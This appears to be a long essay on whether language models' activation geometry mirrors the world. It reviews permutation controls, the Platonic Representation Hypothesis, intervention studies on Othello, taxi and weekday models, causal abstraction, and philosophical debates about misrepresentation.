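When comparing tables of distances, researchers usually shuffle the labels as a control, and the agreement that remains can be surprisingly high. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small language model, Gemma 2, arranges phrases such as "icy water" and "boiling water" in the same pattern as temperatures in degrees. For each concept, they averaged the activations for texts that expressed it and subtracted the average for texts that did not. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures.

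They then calculated "moves", the differences between pairs of concepts, and matched each move between water words with a move between temperatures. For example, they matched the move from icy water to boiling water with the move from 1 to 100 degrees. The similarities among 49 water moves had a correlation of 0.62 with the similarities among the matching temperature moves.

With shuffled labels, the average correlation was still 0.31, because moves that share an endpoint tend to be alike. The steps from ice to slush and from ice to steam both start at ice, and shuffling the labels pairs them with two temperature moves that also share a starting point. The real labels gave a higher correlation than almost any of the shuffles, so the match is probably genuine. But for analogies such as the one between argument and war, the correlation needed to beat 95 per cent of shuffles ranged from 0.54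 to 0.87, so someone who took zero as the chance level would find analogies that the model does not contain.

The water words and the temperatures also illustrate structural resemblance without much first-order resemblance. Corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. However, both patterns are inside the model, because the experiment compares the model's states for words about water with its states for temperatures and doesn't compare either with water itself.

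### How word counts can produce a map

Part of this geometry could come from a simple feature of text. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain that some common training methods push the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) towards a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

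P(a, b) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. PMI is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the PMI is 1 between a season and itself, 0 between neighbouring seasons and −1 between opposite seasons. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have exactly these dot products. The seasons then lie on a circle in calendar order, although the training used only counts of how often words occur together.

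The same could happen with cities if people tend to mention nearby ones together. The success of Barenholtz's static word vectors supports this explanation, since they depend only on which words appear near each other. But they did much worse than Llama-2's activations, so simple co-occurrence is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained only on text must get the rest from more complex patterns in text.

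Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard's account of why word counts contain such information. We use words together when the things they refer to occur together in our experience, as mountains and trails do on a hike. If so, the geometry is not an accident, even if it comes from statistics of text. The layout of France affects which French towns people mention together, and those mentions affect the activations. This does not settle whether the activations are about the towns or about the mentions.

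### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If texts and photographs both carry traces of the same world, networks trained on either might end up with similar arrangements. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed that this is happening, and that networks become more alike as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In their analogy, the training data are the shadows, and the networks converge on "a shared statistical model of reality".

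Their argument idealises the world as a series of events. Each kind of data records every event in its own way, without losing any or confusing one with another. Two events then occur together equally often in pictures and in words, so both kinds of data have the same table of PMI values. Networks that learned this table perfectly would have activation spaces that differed only by a rotation. Huh and colleagues also expected larger networks to be more alike because fewer arrangements work for many tasks than for a few, because larger networks are more likely to reach a shared solution, and because networks tend towards simple solutions.

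Real data do not meet the ideal, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph. The main evidence therefore came from an experiment with captioned images. For each image and its caption, the researchers found the ten nearest images in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. More capable language models shared more of these neighbours with vision models.

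### Correcting for width, depth and luck

Larger networks can also look more alike just because they are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) makes this criticism mainly of measures that use all the distances at once. The best known of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables of similarities much as in the example of the cat, the dog and the truck.

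Suppose two networks have nothing to do with each other. They process *n* inputs and have *d_x* and *d_y* units. CKA depends on the covariance between each unit in one network and each unit in the other, which measures how far the two rise and fall together over the inputs. If the units are independent and each has a variance of 1, every covariance is zero on average. In any particular sample, though, it will be a little above or below zero, and its square averages 1/(*n* − 1). There are *d_x* × *d_y* pairs of units, so the squares add up on average to

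d_x d_y / (n − 1)

With 1,025 inputs and 1,024 units in each network, the total is 1,024, even though no unit in one network is really related to any unit in the other.

CKA divides the total by a measure of how much each network's own units vary together, which removes only part of the inflation. For two unrelated networks whose activations are pure noise, with *d* units each and *n* inputs, a rough calculation gives a score of *d*/(*n* + *d*). That is about 0.5 when there are as many units as inputs, and about 0.9 when there are eight times as many. Real activations vary in fewer independent ways than noise, so they score lower by chance, but their chance scores also tend to rise with width.

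Counting shared neighbours is much less sensitive to width. If the *k* neighbours on one network's list are in effect a random choice from the other *n* − 1 inputs, each has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being on the other network's list too. The expected overlap is therefore

k / (n − 1)

For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is just under 1 per cent, however many units the networks have.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. By chance alone, the highest score tends to rise with the number of comparisons. One roll of a die averages 3.5, but the highest of two rolls averages about 4.5 and the highest of ten about 5.8. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Gröger and colleagues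 show that for *M* pairs, the expected highest score of unrelated networks can exceed the average by up to an amount proportional to √(log *M*). Neighbouring layers are similar, so the pairs are not all independent, but deeper networks still have more chances of a high score, and they are usually wider as well.

A permutation test corrects for both effects:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired images and captions, including any search for the best layers.
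2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the score again with the same search.
3. Do this 200 times and sort the 201 scores, including the original one.
4. Use the 191st score from the bottom as the threshold. The original score counts as better than chance, at the 5 per cent level, only if it is higher.
5. Rescale it as (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), and replace any negative result with zero.

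A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Shuffling keeps each network's width, depth and internal arrangement and breaks only the link between an image and its caption, so any agreement that remains must have some other source. Correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best pair would again favour deeper networks.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which rotates one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The pattern was similar when they compared language models with video models, although a clear trend in shared neighbours appeared only for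 the larger video models.

They conclude that the global convergence largely disappears but the shared neighbourhoods remain. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, but it is much weaker evidence than 0.86 seemed to be. The distances to the shared neighbours do not match either, since a version of CKA that concentrates on small distances showed no agreement after the correction. A photograph of a beagle and its caption may have many of the same neighbours but at different distances.

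Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that have the same distances between inputs must also have the same neighbours. The name comes from Aristotle's discussion of relatives in the *Categories*, not from his doctrine that a knower takes on the form of a thing.

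### Why the measures disagree

Two networks can share nearest neighbours without agreeing on all distances. The cat, the dog and the truck each have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the three points form a triangle in one and a line in the other. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) use such differences between tests of agreement to explain why recent studies of the same models reach different conclusions. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For some pairs of tests, neither is stronger, so the tests form a branching order, or lattice, instead of a single scale. The Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on all distances, which is at the top of the lattice, but its main evidence concerns shared neighbours, near the bottom.

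Shi and colleagues also doubt that the correction shows a lack of global convergence. The threshold for the best pair of layers rises with the number of dimensions the networks effectively use, so more capable models can have a higher threshold, which can cancel a real increase in agreement. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from measurements of single models, which contain no information about whether two models agree. The trend did not change sign when they compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end.

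These results justify caution about the correction. Taken literally, a trend of −0.85 would mean that more capable language models are less like vision models. But the results do not show that networks converge globally, and Shi and colleagues claim only that the question is open.

Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how fine the compared differences are. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that it collapses in larger collections of images, and concluded that networks share only a coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that matching the ten nearest items in a larger collection requires networks to agree about much finer differences. The ten photographs nearest to a beagle may be various dogs in a collection of a thousand, but all beagles on grass in a collection of a million. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed fairly stable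 in several comparisons. This accounts for at least part of the collapse, but it seems compatible with Koepke's conclusion, because networks that agree about dogs but disagree about which beagles are most alike share only a coarse structure.

You et al. found agreement in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and took it to be a global feature. But the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. According to Shi et al., such links make up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees. The result is therefore mostly further evidence of shared nearest neighbours.

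### Alignment without a Platonic reality

The best evidence that a shared arrangement can be informative comes from matching without labels. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to match images to words using only two tables, one of similarities among the images and one of similarities among the words. For ten classes of object there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. In the most successful cases, the pairing that made the tables fit best was entirely correct. A more practical version of the method classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly on a standard test where guessing would give 10 per cent.

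This partly answers Newman's objection, because the researchers found the pairing from the structure alone rather than choosing one to create the match. However, ten broad classes are a coarse structure, and the experiment shows that two models have similar arrangements, not that either arrangement is true of the world.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but deny that this shared structure reveals the fundamental structure of reality. They distinguish several claims that are easily confused, including that networks' arrangements are alike, that they are becoming more alike, that they are accurate, and that they represent what is fundamental. Evidence that the arrangements are alike is not yet evidence that they represent what is fundamental.

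Their clearest example is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for it are both close to words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so none of these can resemble one. The words "hot" and "cold" also have similar positions in different models, but Locke's bowl of water suggests that they may describe our experience rather than anything fundamental.

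They propose instead that networks share structure because people made the data. The same people who write stories about dragons and serpents also draw them, and their texts and pictures have common patterns because their experiences do. The world therefore influences the network through people.

Huh and colleagues could reply that drawing a dragon is also an event in the world, and that a statistical model of reality need not describe its most fundamental level. That seems fair, and Ramidi and Scharp may read too much metaphysics into the allegory of the cave. But their argument still counts against inferring that networks are accurate because they agree. Two newspapers can print the same mistake because both relied on the same press release, and separately trained networks can share the errors and interests of the people whose data they learned from. Data that people had little part in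 selecting, such as readings from automatic instruments, would make a better test.

They also consider whether the training methods might impose a similar arrangement on any data. The permutation test checks this by shuffling the captions. If the methods alone made two spaces alike, the spaces should be about as much alike after the shuffle. Agreement that depends on the correct captions must be due at least partly to what the images and captions have in common.

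### A match before anyone has intervened

Even a genuine match does not show which common feature is responsible. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that similarity analysis has led researchers to wrong conclusions about the mechanisms inside the systems they compare. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network that responds to the animals' shapes and one that responds only to the colour of the ground could produce very similar tables of distances. The match would pass a permutation test, since shuffling the photographs would destroy it, but one of the networks would distinguish cows from camels only by the colour of the ground.

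The tables also leave out much of what the networks might use. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, note that the method reduces the difference between responses to a banana and an armadillo to a single number. That number doesn't show how the parts of either object fit together. They conclude that the entries in these tables are representations only in the mathematical sense, and that similarity analysis alone can't show which information the system's own processes use.

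A match that remains after these controls is good evidence that relations among the vehicles correspond to relations among other things, which is the first of the three clauses of exploitation. It is also likely that something in the data or the training produced the correspondence. The match is much weaker evidence that later layers respond to the distances, or that the network would do worse if the distances were wrong. A model could place the seasons on a circle because of how often people mention them together, and still answer every question about the calendar from memorised sentences.

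## From 2022: interventions that test whether a network uses the structure

To learn whether a model uses its circular representation of the seasons to answer calendar questions, a researcher has to change the activations and check whether the answers change as expected from that circle.

### Why an edit can show use

Suppose a network stores the number of the current month in two entries of an activation, *x* and *y*, and later layers compute the next month from *x* alone. In March both entries are 3, and a probe can recover the month equally well from either, so it can't show which entry the network uses. Changing *x* to 7 changes the answer from April to August, but changing *y* to 7 leaves it at April.

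A probe can also succeed because of a common cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a layer whose activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might encode something, such as alarming vocabulary, that affects both these activations and the refusal by separate routes. The probe would then be accurate even if the probed layer had no influence on the refusal.

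The most informative experiments predict the specific output an edit will produce, since damage to almost any part of a network can change the output somehow. If a network is asked which month follows March, and we replace its state for March with its state for July, the answer should change from April to August.

Kenneth Li and colleagues reported the first well-known result of this kind in 2022. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board and turn over their opponent's discs. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but probes could recover the state of each square from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to turn over a disc, the model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce,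 so games memorized in training cannot explain the result.

Their successful probes were non-linear. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes also worked if the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white".

### A taxi model that seemed to have no map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-east", and the models learned to predict the next move. The most accurate model had trained on random walks, and 99 per cent of its moves were legal. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle. The model also did much worse when they forced it away from its destination on three-quarters of its moves. They concluded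 that it was very far from recovering the real map.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the outputs alone, because a tourist with an excellent map will also give impossible directions if she has lost track of where she is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, therefore examined the same model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the average over all positions to get what they call the intersection's feature. They could then locate the taxi on rides they had not used before by finding the closest average, with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

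To test whether the model used these features, they tried to change the taxi's location in the model's activations without changing the input route. Suppose the taxi is at X, just west of its goal, and T is just north of the goal. The right move is east from X and south from T. The researchers subtracted 1.5 times the feature for X and added 1.5 times the feature for T. In 93 per cent of 200 such scenes, the model then chose the move that led from T to the goal. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it only 8 per cent of the time when they used features of random intersections.

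Across all the scenes they could construct, the edit worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the 4,202 testable intersections. This standard is lenient because, with about six scenes per intersection, random features at a success rate of 8 per cent would work at least once for roughly 40 per cent of intersections. More impressively, the edit worked in more than half the scenes for 94.0 per cent of intersections, and in every scene for 65.8 per cent.

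The experiment also shows that reading a network's state accurately does not guarantee being able to edit it. A linear probe identified the taxi's position with 98 per cent accuracy, but edits along the probe's directions succeeded at most 59 per cent of the time.

A map must also show which intersections the streets connect. To test this, the researchers inserted an intersection's feature into an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the model a move, and checked which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

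The model chooses among the legal moves using a pair of directions in activation space that encode the bearing of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the goal fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Removing a random pair of directions made almost no difference.

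### Where the errors come from

The model fits thousands of intersections into a small part of its activation space, where 244 of 1,600 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variation among their features. The features therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 100, and another intersection's feature has a cosine of 0.6 with the true one. The wrong feature then scores 60 from the overlap alone, so 40 units of noise in its direction are enough to bring it level. If the true signal falls to 50, the wrong feature scores 30, and 20 units of noise are enough.

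This happens mostly when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its goal. Such states are rare in the training data but more common in Vafa's test, where trips were typically 32 moves long instead of 9. Even there, many mix-ups are harmless, because the features that overlap most tend to belong to intersections with the same legal moves. The other mix-ups produced an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of rides.

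If this diagnosis is right, strengthening the signal for the true position should help. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct feature after every move, the share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5 to 2.7 per cent. On the test with forced detours, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so something else must also limit the model there. Vafa and his colleagues seem to have been wrong about the map, but the model is unreliable away from familiar routes, as they claimed.

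### Does the taxi model exploit its map?

Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the model meets two conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. They take its encoding of intersections and streets as evidence of the first, structural isomorphism. They take the position edit as evidence of the second, exploitation, which requires that the structural match explain the model's success.

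"Isomorphism" is too strong a word for a match that recovers about three-quarters of the streets at the first attempt. But the match is not trivial in the way Newman described, because the rides determined which feature belonged to which intersection, and the relation between features is causal, since a feature and a move together produce the next feature.

The evidence that the networks use the structure is good but incomplete. The position edit mainly tests single places, like the experiment that activated a mouse's place cells, but it goes further because the right move depends on where T lies relative to the goal. The street experiment shows that links between features operate inside the network. The evidence still lacks an edit that changes a link, so that the model treats two streets as swapped and takes the wrong one.

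Comparing models gives some indirect evidence that success depends on the match. By one measure, the random-walk model encoded 89.2 per cent of streets, while a model of the same size trained on approximately shortest routes encoded only 12.2 per cent and almost always failed the detour test. However, the two models' training also differed in other ways that could matter. A smaller random-walk model encoded slightly fewer streets than the large one but did better on detours, apparently because it lost its place less often.

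The evidence of use is weakest for the most map-like aspect of the activations. A linear formula that predicts an intersection's latitude and longitude from its feature accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation, compared with about half in an untrained network with the same design. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this layout. The compass is separate evidence that the model uses some spatial information.

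### The weekday loop

The taxi edits move the model from one point to another. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of the path between two points matters. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at one layer for all questions with the same answer, which gave one point for each day of the week. The points lie in calendar order around a loop, as earlier researchers had found.

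The model's outputs form a loop too. For each question, the model outputs a list of probabilities, with most of the probability on the right day and some of the rest on its neighbours. The distance between two such lists, *p* and *q*, is the length of √*p* − √*q*, divided by √2. If one output gives two days probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, and another reverses them, the distance is 0.2.

For each pair of days, the researchers compared the distance along the activation loop with the distance along the output loop. The correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.89 when they used straight-line distances between the activations. For months, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53.

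The 0.99 is not very remarkable, because distances along any two loops that pass through the seven days in the same order, at fairly even intervals, will have a correlation close to 1. On a perfect circle, straight-line distances would also have a correlation of about 0.99 with distances around the circle. The lower figure for straight lines therefore reflects the irregular shape of the model's loops more than the difference between curved and straight paths.

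The interventions are more informative. In the invented example of the seasons, a path around the circle from spring at (1, 0) to autumn at (−1, 0) passes through summer, while a straight path passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every season. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with points along each kind of path between two days.

Moving along the loop from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's answer smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Cutting straight across it made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any day. Averaged over the four kinds of question tested, outputs along the straight path were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those along the loop.

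They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the output loop and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the activation loop fairly closely, scoring 0.77 out of 1, against 0.42 for a straight line. The result was weaker for questions about people's ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

The method itself produces part of the smooth progress from Monday to Thursday, since the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The reverse test and the outputs at points between those averages are better evidence that later layers respond to position on the loop. But the activations come from layer 28 of 32, where the model has probably already computed its answer, so the experiment could show only how the last few layers turn that answer into words. Testing whether the model uses the loop to count days would require distorting the loop at an earlier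 layer and checking whether the model miscounts.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a better structure improves performance. The models had to learn whether "left" or "right" was the correct response to each of four nonsense words. Occasionally all the correct responses reversed without warning, so a model that had learned this pattern could change all four after a single mistake. When Zeng and Wang trained the higher layers towards a geometry that separated the current rule from the word, the models made this switch in 2.7 times as many sessions. But training can change much else in a network, so the improvement may not be due to the geometry alone.

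### States the network never enters

An edit can also produce a misleading result by putting a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose two entries of an activation, *x* and *y*, are always equal in normal use, and the output is

x + 10 × max(0, x − y)

On any ordinary input, the second term is zero and the output is just *x*. If both entries are 2 and a researcher changes *x* to 5, the output becomes 5 + 10 × 3 = 35. Her change has activated a part of the network that otherwise does nothing, so she might wrongly conclude that *x* has a large effect.

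*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways, producing results that seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

The taxi edits may have this problem, because the chosen strength of 1.5 exceeds the average difference between two positions. At a strength of 1, the success rate on the same 200 scenes was 76.5 per cent, compared with 93 per cent at 1.5. That is still far above the rate for random intersections, and an accidental pathway seems unlikely to produce the one correct move so often. Steering along the weekday loop reduces the risk by staying near activations that occur naturally, although the model may never enter a state that is the average of many activations or a point between two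 averages.

### From the tested prompts to new ones

Even a clean edit supports only a limited conclusion. According to Joshi and colleagues, if changing some activations makes a model refuse requests, we can conclude that the change has this effect under the conditions we tested, but not that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the edit will work against new ways of tricking the model. They cite cases in which removing a group of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the finding did not carry over to other prompts.

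They recommend that researchers state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which edits would reveal it, and which other explanations would fit the same results. Some researchers prefer a more pragmatic standard and judge a method by whether it succeeds at a measurable task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success at one task doesn't tell us when to expect success at another. This seems right whenever a method has to work in new conditions, as it would for someone monitoring a model for dishonesty. The edits in the weekday study, for example, show what happens in short questions about adding days, but not whether the same loop has any effect when the model plans a meeting.

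### Matching any network to any algorithm

The most general challenge concerns a method called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early version, in which researchers propose a simple algorithm, look for parts of a network that correspond to its variables, and test the correspondence by editing those parts. In one standard task, the network is given two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares the two.

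Suppose the input is two circles followed by a star and a square. The first variable is "match", the second is "mismatch", and the answer is no. We run the network on a second input that begins with a mismatched pair, take the part of the activation that supposedly holds the first variable, and copy it into the original run. Both variables should now be "mismatch", so the answer should change to yes. The network's score is the proportion of such swaps after which it gives the same answer as the algorithm.

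Researchers rarely find one variable in one group of neurons, so they first apply a map that redescribes the activation in new coordinates. Most use a linear map, which in practice often just rotates the space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, a network that solves a task will match any algorithm that solves it, provided that:

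- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- every possible output can be reached from some activation at each layer;
- the network is large enough, and has its parts in a suitable order, for the algorithm to fit.

The map used in the proof is in effect an enormous lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so we can label that activation with the values the algorithm's variables have for that input. When a swap produces a new combination of values, we assign the combination to an activation from which the network gives the required answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

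Sutter and colleagues' experiments go beyond their theorem. In one task, a model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible enough map, an algorithm for this task got perfect scores on untrained language models, which can't do the task. A trained map can therefore supply a computation that the network does not perform.

The theorem resembles Newman's result that any collection with enough members has any structure we like, if we may choose the relation afterwards. The activations supply enough distinct items, and the unrestricted map lets us label them however we like. But the theorem also requires the network to give the right answers, whereas Newman's result requires only enough members. The theorem is weaker in that respect, since it doesn't imply that a network that adds also multiplies.

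But it is more troubling in another way, because a natural reply to Newman, that the relation must have real effects, does not rule it out. Edits made through the maps of Sutter and colleagues do have the effects the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw a similar comparison with Putnam's argument that a rock runs every program. Philosophers had expected that requiring the right causes and effects would block such arguments, but it apparently does not if any map is allowed.

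### Restricting the map

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate an activation space but cannot relabel its points one by one. The theorem then no longer applies. In the experiment with names, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot use this to prove that linear maps are the right ones. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself on the task.

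Requiring linearity might also rule out real structure. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a fully trained large language model encodes non-linearly, but they cite small networks that do so when they memorise sequences. In those networks, each symbol has a direction, and its place in the sequence determines the vector's size.

A better restriction is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible map on names it had not been trained on, it largely failed. Geiger and colleagues make such generalisation central. A child who really compares pairs by whether they match should be able to do so with arrows as well as faces, and a description of a network should likewise predict what the network does with unfamiliar inputs. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map gives a kind of control over the network, and that the network implements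 the algorithm in that minimal sense, but they don't think this explains much.

As with Newman's problem, it helps to make the choices in advance. For a network, this means choosing the map with one set of inputs, testing it on another, and checking that the same method fails on an untrained network. The taxi study is fairly safe from the theorem because its features are averages and its edit is a simple addition and subtraction, neither of which could compute a route. The weekday curve is also simple, although the reverse test's search for activations was much less constrained.

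The choice of map also affects whether a network can be wrong. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and under that description the network has made no mistake, much as Cummins's faulty calculator correctly computes some other function. Geiger and colleagues say that to call this misrepresentation, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well. We might prefer it because it predicts more, or because a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason is more convincing if misrepresentation is supposed to be a fact about the network, since whether a system corrects an answer does not depend on what we find useful to predict.

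## What the structures are about: the words, the world or the task

Suppose a language model has seven points evenly spaced around a loop, and its later layers use the loop to count days. We can pair the points with the days of the week in 5,040 ways. Of these, 14 keep neighbouring days next to each other, because Monday can go at any of the seven points and the week can run in either direction. All 14 fit the week equally well, so the shape of the loop doesn't determine which point is Monday. Even if we label Monday's point, two pairings remain, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and we need a second label to choose between them.

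Researchers found an uneven loop for the days of the week in Llama 3.1. The unevenness would help the loop resemble the week only if the days were unevenly spaced in the same way, but they are equally far apart. People may mention Saturday and Sunday together more often than other neighbouring days, though. If so, a loop with those two points close together would match how people write about the week better than it matches the week itself.

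The labels could come from the inputs, so that a point stands for Monday because the word "Monday" produces it, or from the outputs, so that it stands for Monday because it makes the model print "Monday". The two normally agree, but they would differ if damage to the last layer made Monday's point produce "Tuesday". Going by inputs, the point would still stand for Monday and the model would be printing the wrong word, whereas going by outputs, it would stand for Tuesday and the model would have mapped the question to the wrong point. The training history favours the first description, because training connected the point with "Monday" as both input and output. It is still unclear whether the point stands for a day or only for a word.

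### A horse, or a cow at night

In 1987 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that causes alone cannot settle what a state represents, although inputs look like the most natural source of content and a state that horses cause seems to be about horses. In a standard example, someone looks out of her window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse, so a cow has caused her horse state. If a state represents whatever causes it, hers represents "horse, or cow at night", and she has made no mistake, because the animal is a cow at night. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement. The white wall under a red bulb raised the same problem.

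To count only what causes the state in good conditions, we seem to need to know what the state is for before we can say which conditions are good. Daylight, for example, is good for recognising a horse but bad for recognising a star.

Causes also form chains. Landau and Keren point out that a dog affects the brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and it is unclear why the dog, rather than the light, should determine the content. The chain leading to a language model is longer: a horse stands in a field, somebody writes about it, and the model processes the word "horse". We can't tell from correlation alone which of these the activation is about.

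Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against the Platonic hypothesis that networks become more alike because they approximate a single reality. Suppose two networks both respond to badly lit horses as they do to dogs. Their activations will match whether the shared state means "dog" and is wrong about the horses, or means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is right about both. Matching activations therefore support only the weaker claim that networks develop similar useful structures.

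This argument is convincing. Landau and Keren also suggest that the disjunction problem has practical consequences, because larger networks offer more opportunities for chance agreement, as Gröger and colleagues found. But chance agreement seems to be a different problem, because it tends to disappear with new data, while cows at night would keep causing the horse state however much data we had.

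### Two meanings, or one meaning and some mistakes

John Wentworth and Steve Petersen apply the problem to interpretability in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Suppose a researcher collects the hundred photographs that most strongly activate some direction in an image network, and finds 92 horses and 8 cows at night. She would probably call the direction polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated meanings. But it may mean only "horse" and sometimes be wrong. Both descriptions fit the photographs, and a larger collection wouldn't decide between them. If she looks for a direction that is active for all horses and nothing else, she may never find one, because the network confuses the two animals.

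The confusion could also come from her method. One reader of the conversation pointed out that tools for finding directions are imperfect, so the cows might activate the direction she found but not the one the network uses. Later layers might also correct the error, in which case the network as a whole would not misclassify the cows. Another reader doubted that a network needs a horse detector. It could recognise horses by combining many parts that each respond to an odd mixture of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, and then no single part would be misclassifying the cow.

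### What training selected a state to do

Teleosemantics answers the disjunction problem by appealing to functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because only the pumping helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A heart that stops fails to perform that function. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed different versions of the view that some inner states have the function of indicating something. When such a state occurs without the thing it should indicate, it misrepresents.

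In a trained network, training takes the place of evolution. Suppose developers train a network to caption photographs. After each batch, the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in a way that would have made the captions more accurate. Connections that activate a certain direction for horses grow stronger because they improve the captions for horses. The same connections may also activate it for cows photographed at night, but this makes those captions worse, or such photographs are too rare to matter. The network therefore has this direction because it improved captions for horses, and its function is to indicate horses.

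Wentworth and Petersen conclude that interpretability researchers need to ask what training optimised a direction for, as well as when it is active. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this is the right solution, but he says it at least addresses the problem, which purely correlational methods do not.

The result depends on the training data. If the original caption writers had also mistaken cows at night for horses, training would have rewarded the same response to both animals, and it would be much harder to say that the network was wrong about the cow by the standard of its own training.

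One reader objected that perhaps none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night, in which case evolution would never have selected against mistaking one for a horse in the dark. The teleosemantic reply is that selection did not favour the confusion either, so it is a by-product, like the noise of the heart. Williams gives Nicholas Shea's example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The frog does this because such things have tended to be flies, or nutritious objects, which explains why catching a black speck that is neither is a mistake. It is less clear that this history determines whether the frog represents "fly" or "nutritious object", because the flies it caught were also nutritious.

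### Swampman and the accidental network

The view that content depends on a history of selection or learning has a strange consequence. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact molecular copy of a person. This "Swampman" would talk and act like the original, but on this view none of his inner states would be about anything, because he would have no such history.

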